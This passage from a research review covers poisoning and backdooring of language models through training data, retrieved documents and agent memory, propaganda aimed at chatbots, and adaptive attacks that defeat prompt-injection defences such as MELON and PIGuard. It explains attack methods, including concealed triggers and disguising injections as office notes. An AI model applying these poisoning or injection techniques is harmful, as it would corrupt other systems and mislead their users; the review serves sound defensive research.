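1. It proposes a trigger phrase that fits the topic.
2. It writes instructions containing the trigger, with answers that show the behaviour.
3. It reviews each pair, then accepts it, rewrites it or throws it out, with at most three rounds of review.
4. It chooses the training settings and fine-tunes the target model on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs.

A complete run with 100 poisoned examples takes about 21 minutes and costs roughly 30 cents for the processor and two cents for the language model.

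Li and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mixing 10 to 200 poisoned examples into 1,000 clean ones. In the first task, the trigger was meant to make the model recommend a certain restaurant chain. It worked 94% to 96% of the time with 200 poisoned examples, and 31% to 61% of the time with 10. Four older methods with hand-made triggers did about as well with 200 poisoned examples (89% to 100%).

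The agent's main advantage was concealment. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out poisoned prompts, it caught nearly all of those from the two crudest older methods, 40% to 70% of those from the two subtler ones, and only 5% to 8% of the agent's. However, the suspiciousness score is calculated for one example at a time. The same phrase repeatedly leading to the same brand reveals such a backdoor, but a defender can see that pattern only by comparing many examples.

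Removing the backdoor after training didn't work well either. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues tried further fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and two specialised defences. Across two tasks, the agent's backdoors still worked 69% to 93% of the time, and the hand-made ones 64% to 96%. Li and colleagues conclude that agent-made backdoors are harder to remove, but the agent's were the hardest to remove in both tasks under only one of the four defences.

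The main results also don't include an unpoisoned model's success rate on the first task. Such a model might well name a famous chain when someone asks about the kind of food the chain sells, so some of the "backdoor" that survived the defences may be ordinary behaviour.

The attack succeeded less often on harder tasks. In the second task, the trigger was meant to make the model state a falsehood about a company. With 200 poisoned examples, this worked 63% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 90% for the best hand-made trigger. The third task used a 14-billion-parameter model that reviews scientific papers. A sentence hidden in the abstract produced a favourable review at most 56% of the time, even when half the training data was poisoned.

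Li and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got a success rate of 99.85% on GPT-4o. In that test the attacker runs the entire fine-tuning job, so nobody is harmed until someone else uses the resulting model. A more likely victim is a developer who downloads a fine-tuning dataset or buys one from a contractor.

Attackers can also poison training data indirectly. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a more capable one at work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack in which a prompt injection misleads the capable agent during recording, and the smaller agent then learns the bad behaviour. The survey also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on data that was 2% poisoned cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 94% to 4%.

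### Documents that a model looks up

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. A typical system turns the question and each document into vectors, picks the documents closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. Poisoned documents in that collection affect answers immediately, without any retraining of the model.

A poisoned document works only if the search retrieves it and its text leads the model to the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG, from 2024, builds the document in two parts for this reason. One part resembles the expected question, and in the simplest version is just the question. A language model writes the other part to support the false answer, and the attacker checks that a model reading it gives that answer. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) warns that agents sharing a knowledge source could all pick up the same false information.

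Agents also keep records of past tasks and look up similar ones later. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two attacks on this memory. AgentPoison computes a trigger that gives any request containing it an unusual vector, close to those of the attacker's records and far from those of other records. Requests without the trigger retrieve normal records, so the attack creates a backdoor without changing the model's weights. AgentPoison requires a way to place the attacker's records in the memory, whereas MINJA requires only the ability to send the agent requests. In MINJA, the attacker words these requests so that the agent itself records a harmful chain of steps. The attacker then gradually shortens the requests until the stored record looks like the result of an ordinary one.

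These attacks are easier to undo than poisoned training, because an operator who finds a bad document or record can delete it. A log of who supplied each record would make others from the same source easier to find. This works less well against MINJA, where the agent itself writes the records, unless the log also notes whose request led to each one.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

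In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the others got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

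With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a corpus of T tokens the poisoned share is

250 × 1,680 / T = 420,000 / T

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that is poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
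| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If 250 documents were also enough for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000028% of it. This extrapolates well beyond the tested range. But if it holds, a growing corpus helps the attacker, who has more places to plant the documents.

Souly and colleagues think larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it teaches the model to respond differently. The second reason wouldn't apply to an attacker who wants to change what a model says about a well-known subject, because the poisoned documents would compete with everything else written about it.

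The pattern also appeared in two other settings. In one, the researchers took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained in a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed for this changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

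The result is narrower than many accounts suggest. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

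Souly and colleagues also point out that the poisoner moves first. The defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. With jailbreaks the order is reversed, and attackers can study a defence before they attack it. Inspecting the finished model is still hard, because a backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests unless one of them contains the trigger.

### From a web comment to a training set

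Poison also has to reach the training data. Souly and colleagues put theirs there themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely it is that text posted in a website's comments would get there. They didn't post anything on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, replaced the existing comments with poison and ran the pages through the open filters behind Dolma 3, a public training set:

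- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page.
- 5.5% of those survived the filters for formatting, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 random pages. That figure includes pages with nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 crawled pages, if every one of the 6,300 accepted the comment.

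Graf and colleagues take their target of 250 poisoned samples from Souly and colleagues, but the poisoned comments are much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough to create a backdoor.

The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. They let through 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% with poisoned ones. Many developers now also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this destroyed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

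They then trained small models on text containing known amounts of poison that favoured one company over a rival, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. With no preference the score would be 50%:

| Model | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| The same, after fine-tuning as an assistant | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
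| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning as an assistant | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The poison clearly changed the raw models, but fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the effect, and it removed more in the larger model. Even 0.001% of the training data for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post comments on roughly 260,000 pages to shift the finished assistant by two percentage points.

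Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Comparing successive crawls of a page would show which text appeared recently. Websites could require people to log in before they post. These checks depend on where text came from, so they should work on fluent poisoned text that a quality filter or a GPT-4 judge would pass.

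### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known alleged case of mass poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Much of this material is copied. The German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources for the network's German edition were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

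The sites are so awkward to use that researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that people were not the intended audience. They named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they describe getting chatbots to repeat propaganda as a potential intent, and the evidence supports little more than that.

The network could influence a chatbot if its articles get into the training data, or if the chatbot finds them in a web search and repeats them. Most published tests concern the second route or can't distinguish it from the first.

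Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, criticises the audit for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

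All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. This explanation is compatible with grooming, though the researchers see it as an alternative. A propagandist who invents an event creates a subject that nobody else has written about, and the study acknowledges that someone may create a void on purpose.

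*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% of those cases, and Mistral in 20%. Across all answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

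The audits' results differ mainly because they used different questions. The rates of a third, 5% and 70% all come from questions that researchers built around known propaganda, and none of them measures how often an ordinary user encounters it. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate this and arrives at 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. Its estimate combines four rough figures. To get the first, it multiplies each country's population by the share of people who get news from chatbots and treats the result as a number of monthly visits, so the total could easily be several times too high or too low.

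A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found little sign of the Pravda network in 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't fully explain the citations either. The language of the question seems to matter more, probably because a search in Russian finds more Russian state media.

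The evidence on training data is thinner. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned them, because the training data of the largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

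The same test failed for a site from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge accidentally kept most of its text out of Common Crawl, because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. That seems too confident given the Doppelgänger result, and a model that can recite an article may still answer questions about its subject correctly.

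DFRLab also cites the finding about 250 documents and says that only complete retraining can remove such poison. But the 250-document experiment used a trigger that appears nowhere else, whereas claims about the war in Ukraine compete with a vast amount of other text. Experiments by Graf and colleagues also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a planted opinion, at least in small models.

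The best evidence that propaganda in training data changes models comes from research on state media in general. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training set matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The rate was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama-2-13b further on such material. After 6,400 documents, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

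Those documents came at the end of training, where they probably had more influence than the same number scattered through a huge corpus would. In commercial models, Waight and colleagues could only show a correlation. In 75.3% of comparisons, human judges rated the answer to a question in Chinese as more favourable to China than the answer to the same question in English. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language doesn't need to target chatbots to get this effect. The Pravda network has a harder task because it must compete with independent reporting in most of its languages.

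Developers can filter out such sites by name. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM*, an open language model, removed domains under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network, and believe they were the first to filter propaganda this way. A list of domains is easy to apply but misses copies on other sites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos describes propagandists placing false stories on sites that look trustworthy. GDI used a list of 191 sites to filter Claude's web searches. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the filter and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed.

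## Why defences that pass fixed tests fail against adaptive attacks

Unlike someone who poisons data, someone who attacks with altered images or hostile prompts usually acts after the defender. Once a developer publishes or deploys a defence, attackers can study it for as long as they like. Many tests of new defences omit this step and use only attacks that are older than the defence.

Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A developer who tests with a known attack a₀ measures S(a₀, d). An attacker who moves second picks whichever attack works best against d, so the number that matters is

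max over a of S(a, d) ≥ S(a₀, d)

Testing against a known attack can underestimate the danger but not overestimate it, and the inequality doesn't limit the size of the gap. Developers can also widen the gap unintentionally. If they adjust a defence until it does well against a₀, the right-hand side falls, but the left-hand side may not. For example, a filter that stores 1,000 known jailbreaks and blocks only exact matches has a 0% attack success rate on those 1,000, but an attacker can get past it by changing a word. Real defences generalise better than this, but a test on old attacks can't show how much better.

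An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a defence is, because nobody can try every attack. A single attack that the testers missed can still break a defence that passed.

### Detectors and masked gradients

Image researchers learned this first. By 2017 they had mostly failed to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, and several groups were trying to detect and reject the images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke ten of these detectors. One was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had generated to fool the original classifier. When they ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation was only about 10% larger.

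Another detector was a separate network, so an attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one imaginary classifier with an extra label, whose score is

(detector's score + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary label)

The detector's score is positive for images it classifies as adversarial. If the highest ordinary score is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra label a score of 15, so the merged classifier chooses that label, whereas a detector score of −0.5 gives it only 5, so the classifier chooses a digit. An ordinary attack that pushes the merged classifier towards a wrong digit therefore gets past both networks, and this attack succeeded every time.

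In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking gradients, which leaves an attack no useful gradient to follow. Some included a step that software can't differentiate. Others changed each input at random, or ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got around each of these obstacles. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the last. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy, and its developers' claims held up.

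A developer can check for signs of masked gradients with little effort. A one-step attack may succeed more often than a many-step one, or an attack without gradients may succeed more often than one with them. Another sign is a success rate below 100% after the tester removes the limit on the perturbation. Without that limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so any failure means that the attack isn't working properly.

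The same problem has reappeared with language models. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 defences meant to stop people from removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Their developers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks. All 15 have the same weakness, which is that they hide or misdirect the attacker's path.

### The twelve-defence study

The most thorough test of defences for language models is by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who released it in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They argue that evaluation had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier. Researchers were testing new defences on lists of old prompts, or running a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

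Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences with four versions of the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating attacks.

- The gradient version is GCG, with the model's loss as the score. The researchers consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used this one on a single defence.
- The reinforcement-learning version trains an attacker model that has no safety training. The attacker receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It gets five tries in a session, seeing the reply and a score after each, and there are 32 sessions per test case. Training then makes high-scoring attacks more likely.
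- The search version keeps a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them, along with their results, and writes eight new candidates. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a bare pass or fail would not show the search which failures were close. The pool keeps the best attempt for each range of length and diversity, so near-copies of one attack can't fill it.
- The human version was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and shorter attacks scored more points.

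The researchers tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles email, calendars and chat. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out an instruction hidden in something it reads. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, which makes a direct comparison possible. The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. In the table, Meta-SecAlign is the Llama model whose developers trained it to ignore injected instructions, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

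| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Meta-SecAlign, fixed attack | Meta-SecAlign, search | Tasks completed with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 72% |
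| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 58% |

The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks. Spotlighting appears to lower the fixed-attack rate to 1%, but only when added to Meta-SecAlign. On Gemini, it barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack.

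The fixed test also could not measure whether defences helped GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, because the template never worked on it, even without a defence. Every defence would have had a perfect score of 0% successful attacks. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

The other four defences were tested on different benchmarks, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Reinforcement-learning attacks broke RPO in 98% of cases, and Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel in 100%.

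### Why the defences failed

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO all change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that an injection distracts the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks instead presented the hostile action as a step that the task required, so a model that stuck to the task still carried it out. RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against a collection of jailbreaks. New jailbreaks got past it, including ordinary requests for fiction. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and without them.

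Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The developers generated these examples in advance using rules and optimisers, and the models' resistance didn't extend far beyond them. The trained attacker usually succeeded by disguising its prompts as messages from the system's operator. Image classifiers trained only on one-step attacks had failed against PGD in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps generating new attacks against the current model.

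Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate neural networks that check text for attacks. An attacker can fool the filter too, as Carlini and Wagner's merged classifier had shown for images. Injections are also hard to filter because whether an instruction is hostile often depends on context. The successful attacks tended to read like office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an extra step. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail between colleagues.

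PIGuard was the most resistant of the 12, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. With Protect AI the agent completed just as few tasks, yet 90% of the attacks still got through, so PIGuard's resistance probably doesn't come only from blocking more of everything. It is unknown whether PIGuard would stay as resistant if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms. PromptGuard stopped very little, but it lowered task completion by only two percentage points on Gemini, so it doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' description of all the filters as seriously harming usefulness.

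Data Sentinel and MELON depend on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it. The trained attacker failed at first, had a few partial successes midway through training, and quickly refined them. Its attacks redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. They made a system meant for judging sentiment classify spam instead, with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

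MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material itself must have prompted it, so MELON flags the action. The search found attacks that avoided this by chance in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers gave the search a description of how MELON works, it produced instructions that applied to the user's real task but not to a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

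Recombining old ideas was enough for these attacks to work, as it was for the agents in *Claudini*. The search tried other languages, encodings, fake system logs and similar disguises, and the researchers noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet.

### People against the search

In 29 scenarios, both the search and the human participants attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29 and generally needed fewer queries.

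The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran once. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would improve them significantly. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The result is good evidence that a large crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person outperforms the search.

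A defence that has been broken once can still be hard to break. The researchers recorded the share of submissions that succeeded in matching challenges with and without a defence. With MELON, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, but rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, on one version of GPT-5. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter that only blocks text can't make attacks more successful, so the two challenges must have drawn different people or different amounts of effort. These rates are too noisy to rank the defences, though MELON may well have caused part of the large drop on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

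### Eight defences for agents

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of adaptation more cleanly. It tested eight defences on two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three defences were detectors, four changed the input or the prompt, and one fine-tuned the model on examples of resisted attacks. Of the 100 test cases, half were attempts to make the agent do something harmful directly and half were attempts to steal data.

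Plain injected instructions succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then used GCG and related methods to add an optimised string, adapted to the defence, to each injection, and every success rate rose above 50%. The 9% for the Llama agent is for injections without such a string, so the increase doesn't show that the defences made that agent weaker.

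To get past a detector, they minimised two losses together:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to take the attacker's action, L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless, and α sets the balance between the two. One of the detectors, from the company Protect AI, flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

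Two of the defences, a perplexity filter and paraphrasing, target optimised strings in particular. Paraphrasing has a language model reword incoming text, which usually destroys a string that depends on exact tokens. The attack on paraphrasing adds a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first one. For these two defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that they had optimised against the undefended agent:

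| Defence | Agent | String not adapted to the defence | String adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

Testing paraphrasing on the Llama agent with an ordinary GCG string would have produced an attack success rate of 8%, and the defence would have looked successful. The string was already heavily optimised, but not to survive paraphrasing, so a powerful optimiser isn't enough if its objective ignores the defence.

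The attack needs the weights of both the agent and the detector, and the agents were weak even for 2025. It also controls only the agent's first action. Stealing data requires a second step, sending the data out, and the attack's strings were much less effective at that step. The search by Nasr and colleagues avoids many of these limits because it works from the target's replies, without weights or gradients, and also succeeded on larger models.

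### Objections

Critics object that such studies assume an attacker with almost unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have always judged a defence by the strongest attacker. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

Their own figures are a more persuasive answer and show that the objection is weak, at least for prompt injection. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 to 46 with one, depending on the defence. The highest median in the comparison was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

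Adapting an attack also takes an expert's time, because someone has to read about the defence and work out what to optimise. Coding assistants can now do part of this. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, found the hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Claudini* proposes automated attack research as a minimum test for new defences for much the same reason.

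The objection about feedback is stronger. Someone who hides an instruction in a stranger's email normally never sees what the assistant did with it. The search received the target's output after every attempt and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues point out that the human participants succeeded with only limited information. The participants didn't know whether a defence was present, but they still had far more information than the email's sender would, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and learned whether each attempt had worked.

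An attacker can partly get around this by practising on their own account with the same product. Practising on a company's private system, with its own instructions and filters, is much harder, so the objection still holds for those systems.

Critics can also object that the studies test academic defences one at a time, while companies use several together. Not all the defences are academic, since Model Armor is a Google product and PromptGuard comes from Meta. Zhan and colleagues list companies' use of combined defences among the limitations of their study, while Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combined guardrails. The Meta-SecAlign columns in the table give some idea of how well attacks work against two layers, because each row adds an outside defence to a model that its developers had already hardened. The search succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign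 alone, and adding a second defence lowered that to 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard, which is still far too high. Neither study tested a complete product that also limits queries, bans suspicious accounts and asks the user before it sends anything, so this objection stands too.

Automated grading is less of a problem in AgentDojo than in most jailbreak research, because a program checks whether the agent took the attacker's action and no model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Attacks can fool graders that are models, and even a simple numerical score can mislead. During the attack on StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues report that they checked all the attacks by hand for such exploits. The 98% to 100% attack success rates against RPO and Circuit Breakers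 are probably the results most open to doubt, because the score that the attacker optimised included a classifier's rating of the answer.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusions. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, claims that companies can block particular injection techniques but that general safeguards are impossible with today's language models. The twelve-defence study doesn't establish that, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. A hidden instruction can't add a step to a finished plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. This design also limits what the agent can do. It can look up a meeting and email the participants, but it can't follow a request to do whatever today's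 messages ask, because that plan depends on text that an attacker might have written.

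## Using automated attackers to train more robust models

Designs such as CaMeL protect an agent by restricting what it can do. A developer who wants to avoid such restrictions has to make the model itself harder to fool, usually by training it on examples of attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used training attacks prepared in advance, and new attacks got past both. An automated attacker can instead keep finding new attacks while the model trains.

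### Training as a game

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training for image classifiers as a problem with two players:

minimise over θ the average of [max over a of L(θ, x, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training example and a for any attack that the rules allow. L is the loss, which is high when the attack works. For an agent, x might be a request to summarise an inbox, and a might be the text of one hostile email in it. The attacker looks for the a that gives the highest loss on the current model. The developer adjusts θ to reduce that loss, averaged over many examples.

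Training on a fixed set of attacks isn't enough, because the worst attack can change whenever θ does. Suppose a forged message from an administrator fools an agent 60% of the time and a forged error report fools it 50% of the time. The developer trains the agent on forged administrator messages until they work only 5% of the time. The agent has improved by 55 percentage points on the developer's own test, but an attacker who switches to error reports still succeeds 50% of the time, so the highest success rate has fallen by only 10 points. An attacker that took part in the training would also have switched, and the agent would have had to learn to resist both attacks.

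For image models, PGD finds a nearly worst-case perturbation in a few steps, so developers can rerun it throughout training. For language models, token searches such as GCG are too slow for this, because training requires thousands of attacks on a model that keeps changing. Developers therefore train another language model to write the attacks. Training this attacker takes a lot of compute, but it can then quickly write attacks for many different tasks.

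### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, deals with jailbreaks and repeats these steps:

1. The model, acting as attacker, receives a simple request. Half of these requests are harmful and half are harmless.
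2. It rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. It can plan this in a hidden draft.
3. The same model, now acting as defender, sees only the rewritten request and answers it, again after a hidden draft.
4. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

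If each judgement about the answer is worth one point, the defender gets +2 for refusing a harmful request and −2 for complying. It gets +2 for answering a harmless request properly but 0 for refusing it, so it can't get the best score by refusing everything. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score, plus a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about a simpler version of this game, in which a reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If training reaches one, the defender's answer to every possible prompt y satisfies

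r(y, answer to y) ≥ 0

where r is the score, and a score of at least zero counts as safe.

The defender could refuse everything, which by assumption scores 0, so at equilibrium its average score against the attacker must be at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, and their strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium. So the defender must score at least 0 on every prompt.

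The guarantee therefore depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in practice. It also depends on the reward model, because a harmful answer that the reward model fails to detect still counts as safe. If a model picks its answers partly at random, the proof only limits the average score on each prompt, so an occasional unsafe answer remains possible. The game that Liu and colleagues used for training has extra rewards, such as the attacker's bonus, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. They present the guarantee as a reason to use self-play.

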